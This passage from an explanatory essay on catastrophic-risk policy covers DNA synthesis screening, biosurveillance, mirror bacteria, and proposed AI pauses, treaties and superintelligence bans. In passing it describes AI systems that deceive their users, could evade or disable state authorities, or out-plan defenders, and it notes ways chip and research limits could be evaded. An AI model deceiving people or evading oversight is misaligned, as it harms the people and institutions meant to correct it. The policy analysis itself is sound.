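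The calculation also shows why Sentinel Bio wants secrecy, since an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen doesn't have to guess. This is an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. But regulators and honest buyers need to know who screens, and IBBIS counts screening that the public can identify, which rewards suppliers for disclosing it. One possible solution is to show an inspector each supplier's results and tell the public only which suppliers passed.

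### The rules in late 2026

America came close to this arrangement in November 2026. An earlier framework from 2024 had told scientists with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screened. President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days of 5 May 2025, and they finished 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the replacement, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026. The table compares it with the European and British positions, as Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe them:

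| | What exists | Whom it binds | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Federal policy, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Loss of funding, and up to five years without new grants |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue |
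| United Kingdom | Guidance from October 2024 | Nobody, since compliance is voluntary | None |

Under the American policy, suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check who their customers are and keep records for at least eight years. The screeners must report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI, which helps deal with attackers who try again. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory. New ones will have to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST checks.

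Private laboratories and companies fall outside it. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may find it simplest to screen them all, but one with only private customers has little reason to screen any. NTI wants Congress to pass a law covering every supplier, and there are bipartisan bills in the Senate and the House. British ministers are also considering legislation, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

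Specialists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a news story in *Science*, welcomed the American policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder, but found some of its wording too loose. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that people can make dangerous pathogens without ordering DNA, and she also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals.

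### Is it worth the cost?

Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), who are campaigning for mandatory screening, cite a British analysis in *Competitive Compliance* which found that every £1 spent on screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits. Any such analysis depends on a guess about how likely an attack is. Screening would still roughly pay for itself if the analysts had overestimated the benefits threefold, but not if they had done so tenfold. The figure makes screening look like a reasonable bet, but it isn't precise enough to settle whether the next pound should go to screening or to vaccines.

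The most obvious objection is that attackers can buy abroad. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34%, and China has no national screening policy. Mehta and Hopkins reply that American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers that want their business would have to follow American rules. They think this could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders. Some of the largest Chinese suppliers already belong to the industry consortium. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes an American law that covers the whole market, and an attacker would look for a supplier that doesn't follow it. ChinaTalk suggests adding screening to the agenda of America's AI talks with China.

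Mehta and Hopkins also take seriously the worry that rules would entrench big suppliers, which can afford compliance departments. They propose that NIST publish clear standards and that specialist firms sell screening as a service, so that small suppliers don't have to build their own.

Support for mandatory screening is unusually broad. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that life scientists, technologists and former White House officials signed a letter in its favour in June 2026. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the supporters. Those three have an interest in the matter because, as ChinaTalk notes, the burden of screening falls on DNA suppliers and hardly at all on AI developers. Their support is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their own companies bore the burden.

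### Early warning from sewage

SecureBio, another American non-profit, works on detecting outbreaks early if prevention fails. An ordinary test for a virus finds only the virus it was designed for. SecureBio works on a broader method, in which laboratories sequence the mixture of genetic material in wastewater and other samples. Because sequencing reads whatever fragments are there, it can in principle detect a pathogen that nobody was looking for.

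The difficulty is that sewage contains an enormous amount of other genetic material. Let *n* be the number of fragments a laboratory reads each week, and *p* the share of people infected. The virus then makes up some small fraction *k* × *p* of the fragments, where *k* depends on how much virus people shed. If analysts need *r* viral fragments before they can recognise a threat, they will on average find enough when

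*p* = *r* / (*n* × *k*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts need ten fragments, and that when 1% of people are infected one fragment in ten million comes from the virus. That makes *k* one in 100,000. Suppose also that infections double every three days and that results take a week to come back, during which infections grow about fivefold. For a city of a million people:

| Fragments read per week | Share infected when the sample is taken | Share infected when the result arrives | People infected by then |
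| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 1% | 5% | 50,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 10 billion | 0.01% | 0.05% | 500 |

Reading ten times as many fragments reduces the share infected at detection tenfold, but it brings detection forward by only ten days, because an epidemic with this doubling time grows tenfold in that period. A detector for grey goo had the same problem. Getting results in one day instead of seven would bring detection forward by another six days without any extra sequencing, so a sensible programme would spend on couriers and laboratory staff as well as on sequencing.

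The value of *k* matters just as much. If people shed a virus a tenth as heavily, every share in the table would be ten times higher, at least until the epidemic ran short of people to infect. Nobody can know *k* for a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. The example also assumes that the outbreak starts in a monitored city.

One objection to this approach is that officials may not act on a few odd fragments in a sewer, especially after some false alarms. If 100 cities each run a weekly test and one result in a thousand is a false alarm, there will be about five false alarms a year. That is tolerable if a second sample can confirm or rule out each alarm within a day or two, and if health agencies have agreed beforehand how to respond to a confirmed one. Governments are interested in this kind of monitoring. The Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) announced a new British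 approach to biosurveillance in July.

### Respirators and far-ultraviolet light

Blueprint Biosecurity, also a non-profit, works on two defences that don't require identifying the pathogen first. One is better protective equipment, especially close-fitting respirators that filter the air a person breathes. The other is far-ultraviolet light, a short-wavelength ultraviolet meant to inactivate airborne microbes in occupied rooms. Both are attractive mainly because a virus designed to get past DNA screening or existing vaccines would still have to travel through the air.

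These defences could also make up for each other's weaknesses, though by less than multiplying their effects suggests if they protect people in the same places. Suppose each infected person infects three others, half of them at home and half in public buildings. Lamps that prevent 80% of infections in public buildings reduce the total from 3 to 1.8. If respirators halve whatever remains, it falls to 0.9, and the epidemic shrinks because each case leads to less than one more. But people take their respirators off at home. If respirators halve only the 0.3 infections that remain in public buildings, the 1.5 at home are unaffected, so the total is 1.65 and the epidemic keeps growing.

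A chamber test can show how quickly a lamp inactivates a virus, and a fit test can show how much air leaks round a respirator. But whether people catch fewer infections also depends on where they spend their time and what they do there, so the useful trials are those that measure infections. Such trials are awkward to run for lamps because everyone in a building shares its air. Researchers have to compare buildings, so a trial in 20 care homes is in some ways a sample of 20, however many people live in them. People would also sit under the lamps for years, and a short trial can't rule out harm to skin or eyes that develops slowly.

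Respirators and lamps differ in how they would be paid for. Stockpiled respirators go unused until a pandemic comes. At an invented price of £20 each, BioShield's two per citizen would cost £2 billion in a country of 50 million people. Supplying only the fifth of the population that keeps hospitals, food, water and power going would cost £400 million, and might preserve most of the benefit if everyone else can stay at home temporarily. Lamps would cost money to install and run, but if they work they would also prevent ordinary colds and flu, which would give schools and hospitals a reason to buy them before any catastrophe.

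### The call not to build mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life are "handed", like gloves, whose left and right versions are mirror images and fit different hands. Nearly all natural proteins have the same handedness. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be an artificial microbe with all such molecules reversed.

In December 2024 Adamala and colleagues argued in *Science* that scientists shouldn't try to build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, and that funders shouldn't pay them to, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. An escaped strain could then infect people, animals and plants with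 little to stop it. Adamala and colleagues thought that building one was probably at least a decade away. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund supports discussion of what to do about the risk.

The danger resembles grey goo, but it is more believable in one respect. A mirror bacterium would use chemistry that already works in every living cell, only reversed, whereas Freitas was trying to find out whether an ecophage's chemistry could work at room temperature at all. A sceptic can object that much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium. Adamala and colleagues replied that some nutrients have no handedness, but how well such a bacterium would grow outside a laboratory is uncertain. The most direct way to find out would be to build one, which they oppose.

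Biologists disagree about whether a ban makes sense at this stage. One concern is that a broad ban could discourage work on mirror-image molecules, which may make useful drugs because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down. Adamala and colleagues tried to avoid this by objecting only to whole mirror organisms. If that distinction can be maintained, researchers would lose very little, just as honest engineers would have lost little under the Foresight Institute's rule against free-living replicators. It is harder to decide where to stop between a mirror molecule and a mirror cell, because each intermediate step may look harmless and be useful in itself.

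The American government's policy on high-risk biological research, released on 28 July 2026, forbids seven categories of work. According to Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in the ban. Wain-Hobson, who writes for a group that campaigns against risky virology, calls this "excellent". But as with DNA screening, the ban works through federal funding. No government had prohibited mirror-life research by law, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

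Much of the criticism in the same article concerns other parts of the policy. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight of dangerous experiments, thought the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gronvall said it would have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Forty projects that officials halted in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A rule against building mirror organisms is much easier to follow than a rule against research that might make some pathogen more harmful, and campaigners would do well to keep the two separate. The White House also wants to control the risks of privately funded research, but needs Congress to pass a law.

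## What do they propose against dangerous AI?

Computer chips are the nearest equivalent in AI to DNA orders as a place to stop something dangerous. Developers train the most capable systems on thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so governments could in principle find out who has them. The most ambitious proposals depend on governments being able to do this. The organisations disagree about how much AI development to stop and for how long, and some don't want to stop any of it.

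### Pause, ban, audit or defend

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes the letter as saying that governments should "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories didn't stop by themselves. PauseAI, a campaign group founded later that year, sets no time limit. It wants an international treaty to halt the training of more powerful general systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control.

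The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, is narrower because it objects only to superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it. The demand is only one sentence long and doesn't specify who would decide whether these conditions had been met. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which a wider coalition published in March 2026, repeats the call for a prohibition and adds demands such as off-switches for powerful systems and legal liability for the companies that make them.

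Two organisations have turned the demand into legal text. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, has drafted a bill for the British Parliament. In *UK ASI Draft Bill*, it presents the bill as a first step towards an international agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted such an agreement. MIRI originally meant to build Friendly AI but now wants nobody to build superintelligence, possibly for decades.

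Encode and AVERI would let development continue under closer observation. Encode, an American advocacy group, co-sponsored a 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) wants independent auditors to check companies' safety claims. It proposes several levels of audit, the highest of which is meant to be reliable enough for a treaty between states. Neither measure stops a dangerous project by itself. A company can publish a bad plan, and an auditor needs a standard to judge the company against. But legislators find these measures much easier to accept than a ban, and a halt would also need people who know how to inspect an AI company. MIRI's proposal includes a gradual version that starts with transparency.

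Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested another approach in a 2023 essay, which he called "d/acc". The name is short for defensive acceleration, although the *d* also stands for decentralised and democratic. He proposed speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. Kurzweil gave Bill Joy much the same answer in their argument over nanotechnology.

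MIRI's researchers doubt that defences would be ready in time. Some AI-assisted weapons may be far cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defence wins in the end, an AI that can break into power stations might exist for years before engineers have secured them all. This is a good argument against relying on defence alone, but not a reason to neglect it. Besides defence, Buterin proposed in 2025 that governments prepare a way to cut the world's AI computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency.

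The proposals also address different dangers. Vaccines and secure software would help against people who misuse AI, but would do less against an AI system that can out-plan the defenders and look for whatever they forgot to protect. MIRI worries most about this second danger.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), that would put the United States and China in charge because most of the leading developers are in those two countries. If the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. The two governments would form an Executive Council, with others joining later, and each could veto any decision. A technical body would do the daily work. Its head could tighten a limit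 immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

The draft agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a system for that ability, so the agreement treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would only have to show that a project had broken a limit, whatever its developers intended.

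The main limits apply to training, the process in which a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. The draft counts the arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a training run uses in total:

| Training run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No permission needed |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Approval and monitoring, using only methods on an approved list |
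| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Forbidden |

This ceiling is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, four times the limit. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and California's 2025 law starts at 10<sup>26</sup>, but both impose extra duties above those thresholds rather than a ban. Scher and colleagues set their limits low because nobody knows how large a training run would produce a dangerous system. Under their proposal, people could still use existing models.

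To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. They would use sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, tip-offs and spying to locate existing chips, and would track new ones from the factory. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia data-centre chip) would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

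The 16-chip rule makes a forbidden training run very slow. Each H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them working at half that speed would need about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, though only about 15 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup>. Forty such groups, together worth $20 million, could reach 10<sup>24</sup> in five weeks if they could work together over the internet without losing speed. Today's methods do lose speed when the chips are far apart, so research on better methods would threaten the whole scheme.

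Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The inspectors would need physical access at first, because tamper-resistant devices that could do this on the chip are still at an early stage. Governments would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or makes cheating easier, but explicitly exempt narrower work such as self-driving cars.

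A country that broke the agreement, or refused to join and continued its AI project, would first lose access to chips and chip-making equipment. Sanctions could follow, and if those failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. Those means could include sabotage or a military strike, which could start a war. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues pointed out that conflict between states also weakens defences against other catastrophes. An assessment of the treaty should therefore consider the wars it might cause as well as the AI projects it might stop.

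Scher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their plan. They say that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and that their numbers are guesses. Inspections could leak secrets, and America would give up its lead. Because the chips would stay in place, a country could abandon the treaty and quickly start a large training run, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more. The whole plan also assumes that powerful AI will continue to need a lot of computing power. A different way of building AI, or of getting more out of a model after training, could remove that need.

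### Why a fixed limit loses its force

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If a system takes *C* operations to train today, an equally capable one will take *C*/3<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. For a system that needs 10<sup>25</sup> today:

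| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s at half speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 40 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 13 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4½ years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 18 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 6 months |
| 5 | 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2 months |

After a little over two years, training the system takes less than MIRI's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup>. After about six years and four months it takes less than 10<sup>22</sup>, and anyone could train it without asking permission. By the same arithmetic, a fixed limit permits more capable systems over time. Five years from now, a legal training run just below 10<sup>24</sup> would produce a system that takes 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> to train today.

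Lowering the limit by two thirds every year, the obvious response, would force inspectors to look for ever smaller groups of chips. After five years, they would have to monitor any computer with about a fifteenth of the power of one H100. A good gaming computer already exceeds that, so enforcing the rule would mean monitoring people's homes.

This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well. MIRI's Aaron Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties would reduce effort on such research to 1–10% of its former level. If it fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, five years of research would achieve what six months does now. The system in the table would then still need 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the limit would hardly have to change.

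Progress isn't that regular, though. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven in a single step, so one clever person working in secret could undo years of restraint. But some of the most important improvements work differently in small and large training runs. If they help small runs less, the last column of the table overstates what somebody could do with sixteen hidden chips.

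### Policing research

A treaty that forbids research needs a way to detect it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogues 28 measures that might help, but doesn't try to settle which research to forbid. He reports that about half of the improvements used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that needed fewer than eight H100 chips. The draft treaty would let anyone own 16 without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small in the world.

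Inspectors would be more likely to succeed by watching people. Perhaps tens of thousands have the skills to advance the most capable systems, and testing whether an idea works at full scale still takes a lot of chips. Known AI companies could have resident inspectors, as every American nuclear power plant has had since 1978. Software could search a company's code for forbidden methods and show the inspectors only the suspicious parts. This would protect trade secrets, provided nobody had tampered with the software.

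Secret government projects are harder to detect. Scher's suggestions include rewards for whistleblowers, asylum for their families, and short-notice inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention has long allowed such inspections at any site in a member country, but no country has ever demanded one. A right to inspect may therefore be of little use if governments are too cautious to exercise it.

Scher also lists interviews and lie detectors, though he admits that scientists haven't established that lie detectors are reliable for screening. Suppose, for example, that 20 out of 20,000 researchers are secretly breaking the rules, and a test catches 80% of liars but wrongly flags 10% of honest people. It would flag 16 rule-breakers and 1,998 innocent researchers. Scher thinks that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, but in this example that would mean investigating about 2,000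 people, fewer than 1% of them guilty.

AI may soon do much of this research. That would make cheating harder to detect, because a program is easier to copy and hide than a scientist. But monitoring a program raises fewer civil-liberties problems than monitoring a person. Scher describes some of his measures as undeveloped and others as possibly undesirable, so the catalogue is evidence that researchers are working on the problem, but weaker evidence that they have solved it.

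### The British bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. He had already argued for making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes the bill's definition, under which a system counts as superintelligent if it could seriously damage the country's security because it can evade, disable or replace the relevant authorities. The definition doesn't mention intelligence. In ControlAI's draft text, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the relevant authorities are the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police.

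The draft also regulates what it calls precursors, because waiting until such a system existed would defeat the purpose. Large suppliers of computing power would have to keep a register of their customers and show it to the Home Secretary. Developers would have to take precautions against improving certain skills in their systems, including hacking computers, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing weapons without meaningful human direction. The draft bans automated AI research outright. It contains no FLOP threshold, so ministers would set the details by regulation. They could then update the rules quickly, but developers can't tell from the bill how much computing would bring them under supervision.

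Some of the offences are very broad. Anyone who deliberately tries to materially improve one of the listed skills commits the most serious offence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and good intentions are no defence. A security firm that trained an AI to break into its clients' networks by itself, so that the clients could fix the weaknesses, might therefore be committing this offence. Buterin wants to speed up this kind of defensive work. An exemption for supervised security testing would make the bill easier to justify.

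The ban on automated research, by contrast, has a gap. It applies only if the AI influences the aims or methods of the work and no human has approved them before each important stage, so a company could avoid the ban by having a manager approve every stage without reading the plans. For the listed skills, the draft says that a person's "nominal or perfunctory" involvement doesn't count as human control, but the section on automated research has no such wording. ControlAI could close the gap by adding it.

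The bill applies only to activities in the United Kingdom, but it covers people who direct them as well as those who carry them out. It would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban and hold ministerial meetings on the subject twice a year. Sobel wants AI safety to be part of Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The bill is unlikely to pass, because bills that individual MPs introduce without the government (private members' bills) rarely do. Ministers won't back it, though they are considering narrower national security measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

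### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause covers systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a figure the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. The yearly adjustment would deal with the main problem of a fixed limit if the department's head lowered the figure fast enough.

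During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet public. Taken literally, the rule would also stop a company from retraining its model to fix a safety flaw. The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. A president who disliked the rules could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and opponents of AI in Congress could do the same by withholding money.

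Afterwards, companies would submit their plans before development and get approval before release. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it. The two countries' bills differ in several ways:

| | British bill | American bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence is AI that… | could defeat or evade the state's authorities | exceeds human abilities in most fields, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
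| Computing threshold | None in ControlAI's draft | 10<sup>25</sup> operations, adjusted yearly |
| General pause | No | Yes, until the rules are ready |
| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
| Penalty for a company | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | Forced dissolution |
| Latest reported position | No government support (September 2026) | In committee (November 2026) |

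Sanders and Casar changed their definition within three weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The press release for the version they introduced, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers only to AI that *exceeds* human performance across most domains. A system that did most office work as well as an ordinary employee might therefore fall under the first version but not the second, unless it could also do something like overthrow the government.

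Another provision of the bill is still broad. It prohibits systems with certain "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says include the capacity to deceive humans. MIRI's researchers point out that current models already lie to their users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Unless the department sets a high threshold for deception, the ban could cover ordinary chatbots that have been on sale for years.

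Caleb Max, who leads an industry group, made a similar complaint in TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*. He said some company executives could claim to have already passed the bill's threshold, which would make the bill a ban on AI in practice. He also called the penalties ill-defined and probably unconstitutional. His members have an interest in defeating the bill, but he is right that a criminal law needs a clear boundary.

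ControlAI's leaders, by contrast, prefer a definition based on danger. They praised Sanders and Casar for referring to a system's capacity to overthrow the government, because legislators then don't have to predict how superintelligence will work. Such a definition stays relevant when the technology changes. But regulators couldn't safely test that capacity directly, so they would have to rely on indirect tests and argue about what the results proved. Inspectors can check compliance with MIRI's FLOP limits, but those limits track danger only roughly. A workable law probably needs a measurable limit to trigger investigations and a definition based on danger to guide them.

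Some employees of AI companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes one of them, a Google DeepMind engineer who expects existential catastrophe on the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI, an American advocacy group, shares the concern but declined to endorse the ban and asked for a more measured approach. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, welcomed the sense of urgency but thought the bill overlooked alternatives such as independent bodies to check companies' safety practices, an idea close to AVERI's proposal.

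Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Representative Yassamin Ansari, who helped introduce the House bill, wants her party to take up the pause and the ban on its first day in control. The current bills will lapse when the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce them. President Trump opposes them and could veto any that pass, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

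### Rival states

The most common objection to a national ban is that other countries would carry on. Trump has said that whoever wins the race for superintelligence "wins", and Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. If MIRI's figure of six months is right, a pause by America alone would gain very little time. Sanders and Casar reply that their bill also directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. The controls would slow other countries only while America's allies applied them too.

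A verified treaty is a better answer only if mistrust is the main obstacle. If each government would most like both sides to stop, and fears only that the other would cheat, good inspections could produce an agreement. But a government that expects to win the race and thinks the danger is small would prefer to keep going even if the inspections were perfect. Scher and colleagues accept that neither America nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. Better chip tracking alone wouldn't change that, but if some alarming event changed the two governments' minds, a tested system would help them reach an agreement sooner.

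### Concentrated power

A halt would give governments new powers to inspect companies, track chips and question scientists. MIRI's version would also give America and China vetoes over what everyone else may build. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse such powers, but argue that the present course is worse. They say that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history.

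Their reply is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. If it turns out to be impossible or a century away, governments would have built the surveillance for nothing and might be reluctant to give it up. Time limits would help. The draft lists possible conditions for ending the halt, such as years of successful results in safety research, but sets no date on which the restrictions expire unless governments renew them. With an expiry date, however, one member could let the treaty die by vetoing its renewal. Publishing the inspectors' methods and letting courts hear complaints would provide some protection without that risk.

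### Lost benefits

Stopping AI progress would also lead to more deaths if better systems would have discovered new medicines. How many more depends on how much of that medical progress needs general systems more capable than today's. MIRI's exemptions would let people keep building specialised tools, and Casar, who hopes for medical breakthroughs from AI, stresses that his bill wouldn't pause every system.

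If a halt lasts 20 years and the AI it prevents would have saved a million lives a year, 20 million people die whom the AI would have saved, or 0.25% of a world population of 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, the halt is worth it if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. If the AI would have saved ten million lives a year, the threshold rises to 2.5 percentage points.

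Scher and colleagues start from a 10% chance that AI causes extinction, which they say many experts find roughly right. At that level of risk, a halt that was certain to work would easily pass both tests. A halt with a one in ten chance of working would lower the risk by one percentage point, enough to pass the first test but not the second. If the risk were actually 0.1%, even a halt that was certain to work would fail both.

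## How good is the evidence behind the warnings?

Nobody can find out by counting past cases whether AI has a 10% or a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, because humanity has never gone extinct. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, examined 67 published claims about how likely various catastrophes are. They rated ten methods of estimation, including these eight:

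| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use for a small group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purely philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High |
| Past events and simple models | Low | Low | High |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium |
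| Structured questioning of experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium |

No method is both highly rigorous and easy to use, and the easy ones are understandably popular.

### Past events, models and pure argument

The simplest way to estimate a risk is to count past events and assume they will keep happening at the same rate. This works fairly well for asteroids, which leave craters, but badly for newer dangers. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the world would have a 45% chance of going 80 years without one. If it were 0.1% a year, that would rise to 92%. Eighty years without nuclear war are therefore only about twice as likely at the lower rate, so they are weak evidence for choosing between two estimates that differ tenfold.

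A near miss by an asteroid is evidence about how often one will hit the Earth, and researchers have used false alarms and crises in the same way to study nuclear war. This is reasoning by analogy, because someone has to judge how close each incident came to disaster. The historical record is bound to be misleading about human extinction itself, because however likely it was in the past, nobody could be alive to find evidence that it had happened.

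Researchers can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event by breaking it into steps that have happened before. For example, they can estimate the chance that an altered influenza virus causes a pandemic by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity then fails. Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, who wanted a moratorium on research with such viruses, used a model like this, as did Ron Fouchier, who had done some of the research. According to Beard and colleagues, their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. People can use the model to find out which step they disagree about, but not to decide whose numbers are right.

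Bayesian networks are diagrams of linked events, with a probability for each link. They can represent layers of defence that tend to fail together, as in the earlier example of calm and strained decades. Beard and colleagues found nobody who had applied one directly to existential risk. Scientists have adapted large climate and influenza models, but built them mainly for less extreme conditions, so a catastrophic result might be a real warning or a fault in the model.

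The best-known philosophical approach, the doomsday argument, uses almost no evidence about particular dangers. It assumes that the present is a random moment in human history, so there is a 2.5% chance that we are in the last 2.5% of it. Our future would then be at most 1/39 as long as our past. If our species is 200,000 years old, it has a 2.5% chance of ending within about 5,100 years. Another version gives a 20% chance that we won't survive the next century. The argument may provide a starting estimate of the risk, but it can't show whether DNA screening or a ban on superintelligence would reduce it.

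### Expert opinion

Of the sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, including every source about AI. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), a prominent example of individual judgement, gives his personal estimates for a range of dangers over the next hundred years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the figures are neither completely objective nor precise, and are meant only to show the right order of magnitude. People who repeat the figures often leave out this warning.

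Surveying many experts can cancel out individual mistakes, but only if the mistakes are independent. Specialists who read the same papers and meet at the same conferences may all be wrong in the same direction. The result can also depend on how the answers are combined. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligence at 90%, 50% and 2%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 2%, 50% and 90%. Both medians are 50%, and multiplying them gives a 25% chance of extinction. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 1.8%, 25% and 1.8%, and the median of those is 1.8%.

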